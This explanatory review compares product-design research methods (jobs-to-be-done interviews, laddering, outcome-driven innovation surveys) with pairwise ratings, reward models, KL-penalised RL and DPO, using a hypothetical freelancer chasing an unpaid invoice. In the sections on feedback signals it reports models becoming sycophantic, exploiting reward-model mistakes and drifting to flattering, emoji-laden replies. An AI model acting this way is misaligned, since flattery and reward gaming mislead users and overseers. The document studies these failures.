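# Using product design research to specify what users want from AI assistants

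## What users ask for and what they are trying to achieve

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model trained to answer requests in conversation. To train one, a developer needs a measure of which answers are good, and the usual measure is approval. People, or a model standing in for them, compare responses, and the developer trains the assistant to produce more of the kind they prefer. Product designers have worked for decades on a related problem, which is finding out what customers need before there is a product to approve of. They interview people about past decisions, ask them to choose between carefully varied options, and watch them work. It is still unclear whether these methods would give developers a better account of what users want than approval does, and very few researchers have directly compared them.

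### How developers make an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) describes the result as a document generator that reflects the biases of its data. A second stage, post-training, trains the model to hold a conversation.

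*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the usual steps of that second stage. Developers collect demonstrations, which are examples of how the model should respond, and train the model to imitate them. They also collect preference signals, meaning any record of approval used in training, whether a choice between responses, a score, a thumbs-up, or a judgment by another model. The most typical is the pairwise rating, in which a person chooses the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which scores any response, and then train the assistant to produce responses that score higher. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the choices directly.

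### The unpaid invoice

In a hypothetical case, a freelance translator asks an assistant to write a reminder to a client who has not paid. The translator wants to get the money without losing the client. Reply A is long, warm and well formatted. Reply B is short. It first asks whether the translator wants to keep the client, and it offers a reminder that includes a due date.

A user's request, preference, need and underlying goal are easy to confuse. Suppose a translator asks an assistant to write a payment reminder to a client. The *request* is what the user asks the assistant to do, which here is to write the reminder. A *preference* is an ordering of options, and the translator has one as soon as she likes reply A better than reply B. A *need* is a statement of what a person requires to reach a goal, worded without naming a product or feature. Hers might be "able to press for payment without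 damaging a working relationship". The *underlying goal* is the result the user wants in their life or work, and the response is only a means to it. The translator wants to be paid and to keep the client.

Suppose she picks A because it sounds kinder and looks like more work. That preference is real, but acting on it may leave her waiting for payment, since a client can read three friendly paragraphs without learning when to pay. Or she may know that this client takes offence easily, in which case A could be the better choice. A developer who sees only that she picked A cannot tell which situation she is in.

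B is not obviously the better reply either. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, says an assistant should weigh underlying intent and plausible implicit goals as well as literal wording. The assistant should also assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person wants, and avoid trivial clarifying questions. Most freelancers would like to keep a client, so B's question may waste the translator's time. But her answer would affect the letter, because someone who doesn't mind losing a client can threaten late fees. For unclear cases, the *Model Spec* suggests giving a robust answer or a safe guess, stating the assumptions, and asking questions where appropriate. A third reply could therefore be a short draft with a line saying that it assumes she wants to keep the client. The *Model Spec* also says that, even when an assistant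 understands the goal well, it may not pursue it unasked, for instance by emailing the client itself.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) formally defines the gap between request and goal. A specified goal is misaligned with the true one if some sequence of actions would achieve everything the person specified without achieving everything the person wanted. In the paper's example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule the payment for the end of the month on a credit card. The chatbot pays at once, which empties the checking account and triggers overdraft fees. The rent is paid, as the customer specified, but not at the time or by the method the customer wanted.

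Sikes and Sreedharan then tested whether language models could recover the missing part. They generated 500 standard automated-planning puzzles, hid some of the goals, and gave the models the plan the person had in mind. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, named exactly the hidden goals in 56% of the puzzles it finished in one domain and 15% in another. No model asked a question without being told to, and telling models to ask greatly improved the results in some domains. However, the first prompts called for an answer, so the absence of questions is weak evidence about how an assistant would treat a real customer. Also, another language model, rather than a person, answered the questions.

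### Why needs and goals are hard to read off a conversation

Requests are useful to researchers because they appear in the transcript. In *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025) analysed 1,193 public conversations between people and assistants and sorted what users asked for into 57 types. They classified observable actions because the same action can come from very different motives. For example, a second freelancer might type the translator's exact words while building a paper trail for small-claims court. The outside need that prompted a conversation is also often ambiguous.

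Needs are harder to identify, since customers rarely state them. *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (Timoshenko, Mao and Hauser, 2025) describes how professional analysts do it. For example, a toothbrush buyer complains in a review that the new model lacks the old one's 30-second timer. The timer is a solution, and the analyst looks for the benefit behind it, knowing how long to spend on each step of brushing, which some other device might provide better. Wording the need also takes judgment. "Ease of use" is too general to guide a design, while requiring a product to dry in 20 minutes at 70% humidity is so specific that it rules out ideas designers haven't yet considered.

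The same discipline applies to the translator. If the need is written as "able to press for payment without souring a working relationship" rather than "make it polite," it doesn't assume that politeness is the way to do it, and a neutral two-line note might do better. But a need like this is always someone's interpretation, and people miss some needs. Timoshenko and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which each analyst found, on average, 54% of the needs that the study eventually identified.

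A different difficulty with goals is that they sit inside other goals. The translator wants the money so that she can pay her rent, and one could go on asking why. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates six things that an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. An underlying goal is close to an intention, whether or not the person has expressed it, but it can differ from the person's interests. The translator might be better off without a client who doesn't pay, and a good assistant might mention it, but she is still trying to keep the client.

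### Stated and revealed preference

Two obvious ways to learn what people prefer are to ask what matters to them (*stated preference*) and to infer it from their choices or ratings (*revealed preference*).

The second idea, revealed preference, comes from economics. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 as a way to infer people's tastes from their purchases. Asking people about their preferences is slightly older. *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* (Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, 2019) traces it to the psychologist Leon Thurstone, who in 1931 proposed asking people how many pairs of shoes, together with six hats, would be as good as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. Economists who heard him doubted that such answers could predict what anyone would buy, and the profession made little use of the method for the next forty years. Economists still count choices between hypothetical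 products as stated preference because nobody has bought anything. Writers on AI training, however, tend to treat a rater's choice between two responses as revealed preference. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), for example, says that developers' use of preferences as a stand-in for values comes from revealed preference theory.

Users' instructions can leave out things they care about. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out. To test whether choices carry more information than instructions, they had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write a prompt describing how they liked to choose. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the choices, another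 received the prompt, and each predicted what the person would pick in 13 new pairs.

The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the prompt 71%. Two past choices were enough to match the prompt's accuracy. The participants' prompts seem to have done worse because of how they were written, since prompts that an AI system wrote for the same task did about as well as the choices. The copy with the choices did better for about half of the participants, and the copy with the prompt did better for a quarter. When asked which copy should act for them, participants picked the better one no more often than chance.

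A three-point gap is modest. Ellis and Huang scored both methods by how well they predicted further choices, so the experiment shows that people's earlier choices predict their later ones somewhat better than the other method does. It doesn't show whether those choices were good for the people who made them.

People's choices often don't match their interests. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish the preferences that behaviour reveals from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. Their clearest evidence comes from retirement plans at four companies. Six months after being hired, between 25% and 43% of employees had joined if they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% if the company enrolled them unless they opted out. The change of default is unlikely to have altered what so many people wanted for their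 old age. Beshears and colleagues list five conditions that widen the gap between revealed and normative preferences: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times. At least two of these apply to a translator comparing an assistant's replies when she wants help getting a client to pay. She may have little experience of chasing debts, and she judges the replies before the client has read any of them.

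Gabriel points out that many different sets of motives would make the same behaviour optimal, so an observer who wants to infer the motive has to assume something about how the person reasons. A vote for reply A could reflect a taste for warmth, a taste for length, or annoyance at being asked a question. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that a preference ordering leaves out the reasons behind it and mixes a person's values with impulse, social pressure and passing fads. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale add that a pairwise rating omits the strength of the preference and gives the rater no way to ask for something that neither response offers, such as the phone script the translator might have preferred.

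Users' statements about what they want can also be hard to interpret. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed survey responses from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common wish, at 49%, but some of those people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted the system to voice unpopular views. Researchers need to ask follow-up questions to find out which meaning people had in mind.

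### Where needs research comes from

Needs research consists roughly of going back to people and asking what they need. One branch comes from marketing, where researchers have run "voice of the customer" studies for more than thirty years. They start from interviews, observation and, more recently, online reviews, and produce an organised list of needs, which they then rank using surveys. Industrial designers have used similar research to decide what to build. Timoshenko and colleagues describe a snowplow company that noticed people clearing pavements often have to turn at a right angle from one narrow path into another. No plow on the market could do this, so no customer could have rated one highly for it, and the company built a zero-turn machine.

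Research in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, gives reason to doubt that people follow tidy plans. Shelby and colleagues draw on Lucy Suchman, whose work on "situated action" showed people adapting from moment to moment and inventing workarounds that the system's designers had not foreseen. If that is right, users form some of their goals while they work, and an interview beforehand would miss those goals.

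Three methods from product design research could be used to study what people want from AI assistants. In jobs-to-be-done research, researchers use interviews and surveys to find out what progress a person was trying to make in a particular circumstance, and which of the resulting needs existing products meet poorly. In conjoint analysis, researchers show people options that differ in several properties at once and estimate from their choices how much each property matters to them. In ethnographic observation, researchers watch people work in their usual setting and ask about the work as it happens.

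Whether any of these methods is useful to a developer depends on what it records, whether that record reveals the user's goal or only something that often accompanies it, and whether the developer can turn the record into training data. A method can reveal the goal without producing usable training data. An hour's interview with the translator might establish beyond doubt that she wants to keep the client, but it would give the developer only a transcript about one person and one invoice, whereas her click on reply A can be used for training immediately.

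## How pairwise ratings and other feedback train an assistant

A click on reply A is useful because developers have a standard way to turn many such clicks into a training signal. They use the pairwise ratings to train a reward model, then use that model to train the assistant further. OpenAI made this sequence well known with InstructGPT in 2022, and it is now one part of a longer process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current edition November 2026) describes two other parts, imitating demonstrations and practising on problems whose answers a program can check.

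Lambert recommends having people compare responses from the model being trained, or a closely related one, because models write differently and the scores need to be accurate for this model's text. Some developers also ask raters how strongly they prefer a response, on a five- or eight-point scale, but they often train only on which response the rater preferred.

### From choices to a score

Suppose 100 raters see the translator's request with replies A and B, and 75 of them choose A. The usual way to turn this into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, which works much like the ratings of chess players. Each response has a score, r, and the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

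P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A probability of 75% requires a gap of about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 0.75/0.25, and 90% requires a gap of about 2.2. The probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 2.1 and 1.0 give the same probability as scores of 102.1 and 101.0. A score has no meaning on its own, so a 2 on the translator's prompt needn't mean the same as a 2 on someone else's.

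In practice, a developer can't collect 100 votes on every pair. The developer instead takes a language model, gives it a final layer that outputs a single number, and adjusts it until its scores fit the choices people made. For each comparison, the fitting loss, which training tries to make small, is:

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))) )

With a gap of 1.1 in A's favour, each vote for A adds 0.29 to the loss and each vote for B adds 1.39, for an average of 0.56 over the 100 raters. A gap of zero would raise the average to 0.69. A gap of 3 would raise it to 0.80, because each of the 25 votes for B would add much more to the loss. The loss is smallest at 1.1, the gap that reproduces the actual split.

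Developers want a fitted reward model because it can score replies that nobody has rated, but those scores are less reliable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the Bradley-Terry formula a local approximation and notes that the data don't fully determine the scores of responses unlike those people compared. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes training the AI characters that users chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its reward models predicted annotators' choices in later batches of data only 55–60% of the time for saved conversations and 50–55% when annotators chatted with the character live; guessing would give 50%. Adding the newest batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch to 74% for saved conversations and 67% for live ones.

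### Raising the score without drifting too far

The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises:

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL divergence measures how much the new model's probabilities for different responses differ from the old ones, and β sets how much that difference counts. In the exact solution to this problem, which real training only approximates, each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β).

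In the translator's case, suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A and B. If β is 1, the trained model will favour A by three to one, the same ratio as the raters. If β is 0.1, the same votes will lead it to favour A by about 59,000 to one, so it will almost never write B, even though a quarter of the raters preferred it.

The penalty is there because training tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers can try to correct these mistakes by repeatedly retraining the reward model on the assistant's latest output. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this can instead reinforce the mistakes, because the assistant's behaviour shapes the next reward model's training data. Nie and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with the twelfth version of their model. A reward model trained on user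 conversations scored it above its predecessor more than 70% of the time, yet engagement fell when real users tried it. One visible symptom was a sharp rise in emoji. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as risky.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that a developer doesn't need a separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution above gives a response's reward in terms of how much its probability has changed from the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so putting the reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that the developer can compute from the assistant's own probabilities. Training then increases the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, with both measured against the starting model. This is simpler than reinforcement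 learning and takes less computation, but Lambert points out that training can lower both probabilities as long as the rejected response's falls further, and it is unclear what the model becomes more likely to write instead. The method still relies on the Bradley-Terry model, so it extracts no more information from the translator's click than a reward model would.

### What else developers use

In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says that it trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once and that their relative weights shape the result. It considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its *Model Spec*, and whether users like them. Developers can get signals like these in several ways:

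| Signal | What the developer records | In the translator's case |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A mark for a single response | A rater gives reply A four out of five |
| Reaction | A thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart from a user | The translator gives reply A a thumbs-up |
| Behaviour | What the user does next | She asks for a second draft |
| Model's judgment | A choice or grade from another model, following written principles or a rubric | A model checks whether the letter is polite and names the amount owed |
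| Automatic check | Pass or fail on a test that a program can run | A program confirms that the letter contains a date |

Reactions and behaviour come from real users, but they can reward the wrong thing. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its training for an April 2025 update to GPT‑4o. The updated model was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

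In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which responses from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart reaction, and combined it with other reward models for helpfulness and safety. They gave hearts a weight of 0.1 in one version of the assistant and 0.3 in another, against 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In a live test, the two versions received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than a version trained without them. However, helpfulness scores fell further as the weight on hearts rose, and the tone became noticeably bubblier. With too much weight on hearts, the model started adding closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

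Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be active in their second week. That is some evidence that hearts track satisfaction, but people can keep using an assistant for many reasons. Nie and colleagues were more cautious with such signals. They tried five and kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, which they used only to select training examples. Their main reward came from annotators' pairwise choices.

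Using a model as the judge is attractive mainly because it costs less. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs from about $1 to more than $10 in 2026, while a judgment from a leading model costs less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model reads a written principle and picks the response that follows it better. Lambert's rule of thumb is that model judgments are less noisy than human ratings but more biased. For example, models tend to favour their own writing.

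A rubric breaks the judgment into parts. Lambert's example is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. The rubric has hard rules, such as requiring exactly five artifacts from different cultures and periods, and softer principles, such as clear and engaging language. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and pairwise preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where no program can check the answer. Few studies compare the two directly in expert fields, because researchers have lacked data in which the same experts used both methods on the same tasks.

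Automatic checks work well for mathematics and for instructions such as "start each sentence with the letter g". They help the translator much less, because a program can check whether a letter includes a due date but not whether the client will come back. The leading developers mostly keep secret how much weight they give each signal. Lambert says the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, although developers still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

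### Annotators and users

Most of the people who rate responses for the best-known assistants do it for a living. Developers buy their work from specialist companies and supply detailed written instructions. Lambert cites a six-week contract worth about $500,000, which he considers small. Developers can therefore control which conversations people rate and what they look for, but the ratings are harder to interpret. If the instructions favour complete answers, an annotator may choose reply A for that reason. Lambert treats it as an open question whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

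Annotators also have no stake in the translator's problem, since they have never met the client and won't lose the work if the letter goes wrong. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators' judgments may not reflect what everyday users care about, which is why they used hearts.

The translator knows far more about her own situation, but most users never rate anything. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, and those hearts clustered in a few kinds of conversation, including personal writing and bonding with the AI. Users also tend not to reward refusals, even justified ones. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman, adds that people who judge answers to their own prompts may favour answers that agree with them. A developer may therefore have to choose between a rater who knows the circumstances and one who is more detached.

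### What is missing from a pairwise record

When the translator clicks, the developer gets a record of the prompt, the two responses and her choice, but not her reason for it. With enough data, researchers can recover part of that reason. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, compared a model's responses at successive stages of training, had another model propose plain-language descriptions of what was changing, and kept the descriptions that best accounted for the reward. A short weighted list of these descriptions captured more than 90% of the reward's behaviour. In one safety test, the method showed that training had made a model more willing to discuss illegal acts. A developer could use it to learn that a reward model favours warm letters, but not whether the people who chose those letters thought warmth would keep a client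 or just enjoyed reading it.

Her circumstances are missing too, except for whatever she mentioned in the conversation. A reward model bases its score on the conversation and the response, so the same letter gets the same score for two freelancers who type the same words, however different their situations. The outcome is also missing, because the client may not pay for weeks, if at all.

Her choice also doesn't cover the replies she never saw. Lambert stresses that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives on offer, and both may be bad. If a two-line note with a due date would have worked best, a thousand votes between A and B wouldn't directly reveal it. Nie and colleagues partly deal with this by asking annotators to write a better response when both options break a character's instructions, but writing one takes more work than choosing one.

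A developer could fill some of these gaps while keeping pairwise ratings, for example by telling the rater and the reward model more about the user's situation. Nie and colleagues label each prompt with a "job-to-be-done", which they define as the user's underlying intention or goal, and use the labels to make sure the training data cover a suitable mix of goals. But their annotators rank pairs of responses by how engaging they are, so the goal influences the selection of conversations more than the ratings.

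### When raters disagree

When reply A gets 75% of the votes against reply B, every rater may slightly prefer A and pick it three times out of four, or 75 out of 100 raters may always pick A while the other 25 always pick B. The Bradley-Terry model scores A 1.1 higher than B in both cases. An assistant that always writes A does little harm in the first case, but in the second it always gives a quarter of people the reply they like less.

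Some disagreement is noise. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in one dataset. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 67% to 71%. When the researchers instead tested against one randomly chosen annotator's answer, the same training left accuracy at 59%. But a freelancer who wants a firm letter and one who wants a gentle letter disagree because they need different things, and collecting more votes won't resolve that.

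Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, argue that researchers have focused on extending ratings to new text and neglected how to combine the views of people who disagree. They compare the problem to an election. Voting theorists commonly assume that every voter ranks the same fixed list of candidates, but each rater sees only a few responses, the raters may not represent the people who will use the assistant, and the result has to score responses that nobody has seen. Dai and Fleisig also cite research suggesting that the usual method behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that favours options that beat many rivals across all the ballots. Such a rule doesn't account for how much each voter cares, so response A would still beat response B if 75 freelancers found A a little nicer to read and 25 would lose a client by sending it.

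A single score also can't represent preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose that reply C is the two-line note and that three freelancers rank the replies as follows:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Each person's preferences are consistent, but two out of three people prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. To match these majorities, A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A, which is impossible. The Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three replies the same score and predicting an even split on every pair.

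Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a way to avoid this problem. They fit a model that takes two responses together and predicts which one people will prefer. They then train the assistant towards a mix of responses that no other mix would beat more than half the time. In the freelancers' case, the assistant would write each reply a third of the time. In a similar example with three groups, they show that maximising a reward would produce the same response every time, and that a tiny change in the size of the groups could change which response that is.

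It is hard to say how much cycles matter in practice. Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that when the cyclic part of people's preferences is small, Munos and colleagues' method gives nearly the same result as an ordinary reward. For the freelancers, the bigger problem is probably that the assistant doesn't know which of them it is talking to. Someone who needs a firm letter gains little from an assistant that writes one a third of the time, and would do better with one that asked what they needed or remembered the client.

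### The case for ratings

Developers still have good reasons to use pairwise ratings. Recognising a good letter is much easier than writing one, and, as Koriyama and Liang note, comparisons are often easier to collect and more reliable than scores on an absolute scale. Even at $10 per comparison, a developer can buy a great many for the cost of a programme of interviews.

Raters also react to the actual text. An interviewer might learn that the translator wants to sound "professional", which could describe many different letters, but a rater can reject a particular letter because its third sentence sounds like a threat. Nobody has to predict that problem for it to affect the vote, whereas rubrics and surveys can miss any quality that their designers didn't think to include.

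The method also has a strong practical record. Lambert credits it with enabling the success of ChatGPT. At Meta, seven of the eight models that Nie and colleagues released to the public improved engagement in week-long tests against the version already in use. The largest rises were 8.8% in their measure of engagement breadth and 19.4% in their measure of depth. Over successive versions, the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. These are large gains for a product meant for entertainment and companionship, where longer conversations may be roughly what users want. They are weaker evidence about an assistant for freelancers, since the translator would presumably like to finish her letter quickly.

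Human preferences can also improve the rubrics that might replace them as feedback. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes models trained to write grading criteria for research reports. In one set of results, criteria from a model trained on human preferences picked the report that people had preferred 64.6% of the time, compared with 61.0% when the training reward came from a model's judgment and 65.2% when the researchers combined several rewards. The differences are modest, and the test favoured training on human preferences because it measured agreement with them.

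## Jobs-to-be-done interviews and surveys

Researchers who study jobs to be done start with what people were trying to accomplish when they went looking for help, whereas pairwise ratings can only compare responses that a model has already written. They say people "hire" a product to do a job and "fire" it if it does the job badly. *Integrating Around the Job to Be Done* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2010) defines a job as a basic problem that someone has to solve in particular circumstances. A job can have emotional and social sides as well as a practical one.

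The jobs-to-be-done approach has two strands, which define a job differently. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, and the consultant Bob Moesta interviewed people about particular decisions. Tony Ulwick, a consultant and former IBM engineer, surveys hundreds of people about a long list of needs.

### Reconstructing a decision

The best-known example concerns a fast-food chain that wanted to sell more milkshakes. The chain asked typical buyers whether they would like the shakes thicker, cheaper or more chocolatey, and made the changes they favoured, but sales stayed the same. A researcher then spent 18 hours in one restaurant watching who bought milkshakes. Customers bought 40% of them before 9 a.m. These early customers came alone, rarely bought anything else, and drove off with the drink.

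The next morning he asked buyers what they had bought on other days in the same situation. Bananas were gone too quickly, doughnuts made the steering wheel sticky, and bagels were dry and took two hands. The buyers had a long, dull drive and one free hand, and a thick milkshake lasted 20 minutes. Later in the day, parents bought milkshakes to placate their children, and some got impatient because the children took so long to finish. The same father might want a slow milkshake in the morning and a quick one in the afternoon, so averaging his answers with other people's would give a product that suited neither occasion.

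Christensen and Moesta's milkshake study is persuasive and illustrates well how to ask what job customers want a product to do, but the published accounts are poor evidence that asking this raises sales. Christensen and colleagues write that the improved milkshakes gained share from doughnuts, bagels and boredom, but they give no sales figures and don't say how many people the researcher interviewed. A later version, *Disruptive Innovator Clayton Christensen Illustrates the Jobs Theory* (Christensen, Dillon and colleagues, 2016), gives no sales figures either. In *Customer Segmentation Is Soured by Milkshake Marketing*, Ulwick (2013) writes that he knows of no restaurant that turned the insight into a breakthrough breakfast milkshake. The marketing writer Braithwaite reports a sevenfold rise in sales but gives no source.

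In a second case, a Detroit builder was struggling to sell condominiums to people who wanted smaller homes. Prospective customers in focus groups said they didn't need a formal dining room. In interviews, people who had bought a unit kept mentioning an obstacle the focus groups had missed, which was that they couldn't move until they had decided what to do with their dining-room table. The builder made room for a table, added moving help and storage, and raised prices by $3,500. In 2007 it grew by 25% while industry sales fell by 49%. Because the builder changed several things at once and had no comparison group, nobody can say how much the interviews contributed to that growth.

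Moesta's form of the interview is usually called a switch interview, because it covers the moment when someone changes from one way of doing things to another. The interviewer asks for the events in order: when the person first thought about changing, what else they considered, what finally made them act, and what nearly stopped them.

An interviewer would ask the translator about the last invoice she chased rather than her opinions of AI assistants. Suppose she says she noticed the missing payment, put off writing for two weeks, rejected a stern template from a colleague, and opened the assistant only when her own rent was due. Her job might then be "ask for money I'm owed without putting a regular client at risk". The interviewer would also learn about the two-week delay, which wouldn't show up in a comparison of letters. The translator might gain more from a reminder the day after the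 due date than from a better letter.

### Asking why it matters

Researchers in both strands need a way to get from what a person mentions to what they want. One common technique is laddering, which comes from marketing research on "means-end" theory. The theory holds that people learn to choose products whose attributes bring about consequences they want, and that they want those consequences because of their personal values. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) describes an interview in which the researcher finds a difference between products that matters to the person, asks which side they prefer, and then keeps asking some version of "Why is that important to you?"

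In one example, a woman distinguishes flavoured snack chips from plain ones. Flavoured chips have a strong taste, so she eats fewer of them and doesn't get fat. That gives her a better figure, which supports her self-esteem. After many such interviews, researchers count how often people connect each pair of ideas and map the most common paths.

One way Reynolds and Gutman begin an interview is to ask why someone prefers their favourite brand to their second favourite. This is very close to a pairwise rating with a follow-up question, so a developer could try it without building a new research programme. If a translator picks reply A and the interviewer asks why, she might say that it sounds warm, that warmth will keep her client from taking offence, and that this matters because he sends her work every month. Another rater might pick A because it is longer and looks more thorough, and have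 no further reason. The training data would record the same vote for both, even though only the translator connected her choice to a goal.

People often can't readily say why a feature matters to them. Reynolds and Gutman suggest asking what would happen if the feature were missing, or returning to a specific occasion. They say people typically "discover" their reason this way. But someone under repeated questioning may also make up a sensible-sounding reason, and the interviewer can't easily tell the difference.

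### From a job to a ranked list of needs

Ulwick calls his method outcome-driven innovation. He developed it after working on IBM's PCjr, a home computer that failed in 1984. He wanted to know before a launch how customers would judge a product, so he proposed studying the process a customer is trying to carry out, rather than the product, and finding out how the customer measures success at each step.

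The first stage is a job map. Bettencourt and Ulwick (2008), in *The Customer-Centered Innovation Map*, argue that all jobs share the same eight steps. They also give two tests for each entry. It should state something the customer is trying to accomplish, and it should apply to anyone doing the job. "Check the monitor" fails for an anaesthetist, because the real aim is to learn the patient's vital signs. "Call the supplier" fails because some people order in other ways. For freelancers who want to get paid, a map might look like this:

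| Step | What the freelancer is trying to do | A possible desired outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Decide when and how firmly to press | Reduce the risk of pressing a client who is about to pay |
| Locate | Find the invoice and the agreed terms | Reduce the time it takes to find what the client agreed to |
| Prepare | Put the request together | Reduce the time it takes to word the request |
| Confirm | Check the facts and the tone | Reduce the risk of stating the wrong amount |
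| Execute | Ask for the money | Reduce the risk that the client takes offence |
| Monitor | See whether the client responds | Reduce the time it takes to notice that nothing has arrived |
| Modify | Follow up or change approach | Reduce the risk of giving up on money owed |
| Conclude | Close the matter | Reduce the risk of chasing an invoice the client has paid |

The right-hand column lists needs in a fixed form that Ulwick calls desired-outcome statements. Each one gives a direction, a measure and the thing to improve. Replies A and B differ mainly in how they handle preparing and executing. If freelancers struggle most with noticing late payments, a developer could spend years improving the letters its assistant writes without finding this out.

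A real list is much longer, often 100 statements or more. Ulwick's company, Strategyn, asks between 120 and 1,200 people to rate each statement twice on a five-point scale, once for how important it is and once for how satisfied they are with what they can do now. Each rating becomes a score out of ten, equal to ten times the share of people who answered 4 or 5. The opportunity score is then:

opportunity = importance + max(importance − satisfaction, 0)

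Suppose 200 users of an assistant rate the need "reduce the time spent checking an answer". If 180 call it important and 70 are satisfied, importance is 9.0 and satisfaction is 3.5. Adding the shortfall of 5.5 to importance gives an opportunity score of 14.5. For "get more detail", suppose 80 users call it important and 150 are satisfied, so importance is 4.0 and satisfaction is 7.5. Satisfaction exceeds importance, so there is no shortfall to add and the score is 4.0.

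A developer that trusted these invented figures would work on making answers easier to check, perhaps by citing sources or stating clearly what is uncertain. It might also try shorter answers, since Strategyn treats an "overserved" need as a place to cut costs. "Get more detail" also breaks Ulwick's wording rules, because detail is a property of the response. The underlying need might be "reduce the risk of missing a relevant fact", and people might rate that very differently.

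The average can also hide people who do need detail. Strategyn therefore looks for groups whose unmet needs differ. In a study for the toolmaker Bosch, it found that carpenters who made complicated cuts had 14 unmet needs, while another group who made simple cuts were already well served. Bosch designed a saw for the first group. A survey might similarly separate freelancers who need a firm letter from those who need a gentle one, whereas a single reward score averages them together.

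### Problems with the score

*The Problems with Traditional JTBD Quantification*, a chapter from a practitioner's book, criticises the formula for counting importance twice. Whenever satisfaction is below importance, the score equals twice the importance minus the satisfaction. A need with importance 9 and satisfaction 6 scores 12, and so does a need with importance 6 and satisfaction 0, although the second shortfall is twice as large. A company may have good reason to favour the more important need, but nobody seems to have shown that this weighting leads to better choices of project than the plain shortfall or some other formula would.

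Counting only answers of 4 and 5 also loses information, because it treats a 5 the same as a 4 and a 3 the same as a 1. Eskey argues on Strategyn's behalf in *Quantify Your Customer's Unmet Needs* that the points on such a scale may not be equally far apart, so a share of high answers is safer than an average. That is a fair reason to use shares, but it doesn't make small differences meaningful. With 120 respondents and independent ratings, sampling error alone would give the 14.5 a margin of about 1.4 points in either direction.

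The survey is also tiring. Respondents give two ratings for each of 100 statements, and bored respondents may click the same column all the way down. Ulwick's team tries to keep the survey to 25–30 minutes, often pays people to take it, and discards the 10–15% who appear to be faking their answers. Even attentive people may misjudge what matters to them, which would distort the importance ratings, the part of the score that counts most.

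### Evidence that the method works

Strategyn advertises a success rate of 86%. Ulwick (2016) explains the figure in *Jobs to be Done*. A researcher hired by Strategyn interviewed representatives of 43 of its clients. Their projects had led to 21 launches, and the clients rated 18 of these as successes. Each client chose whether to judge success by revenue, market share, customer satisfaction or return on investment. Clients blamed the three failures on their own handling of the launch.

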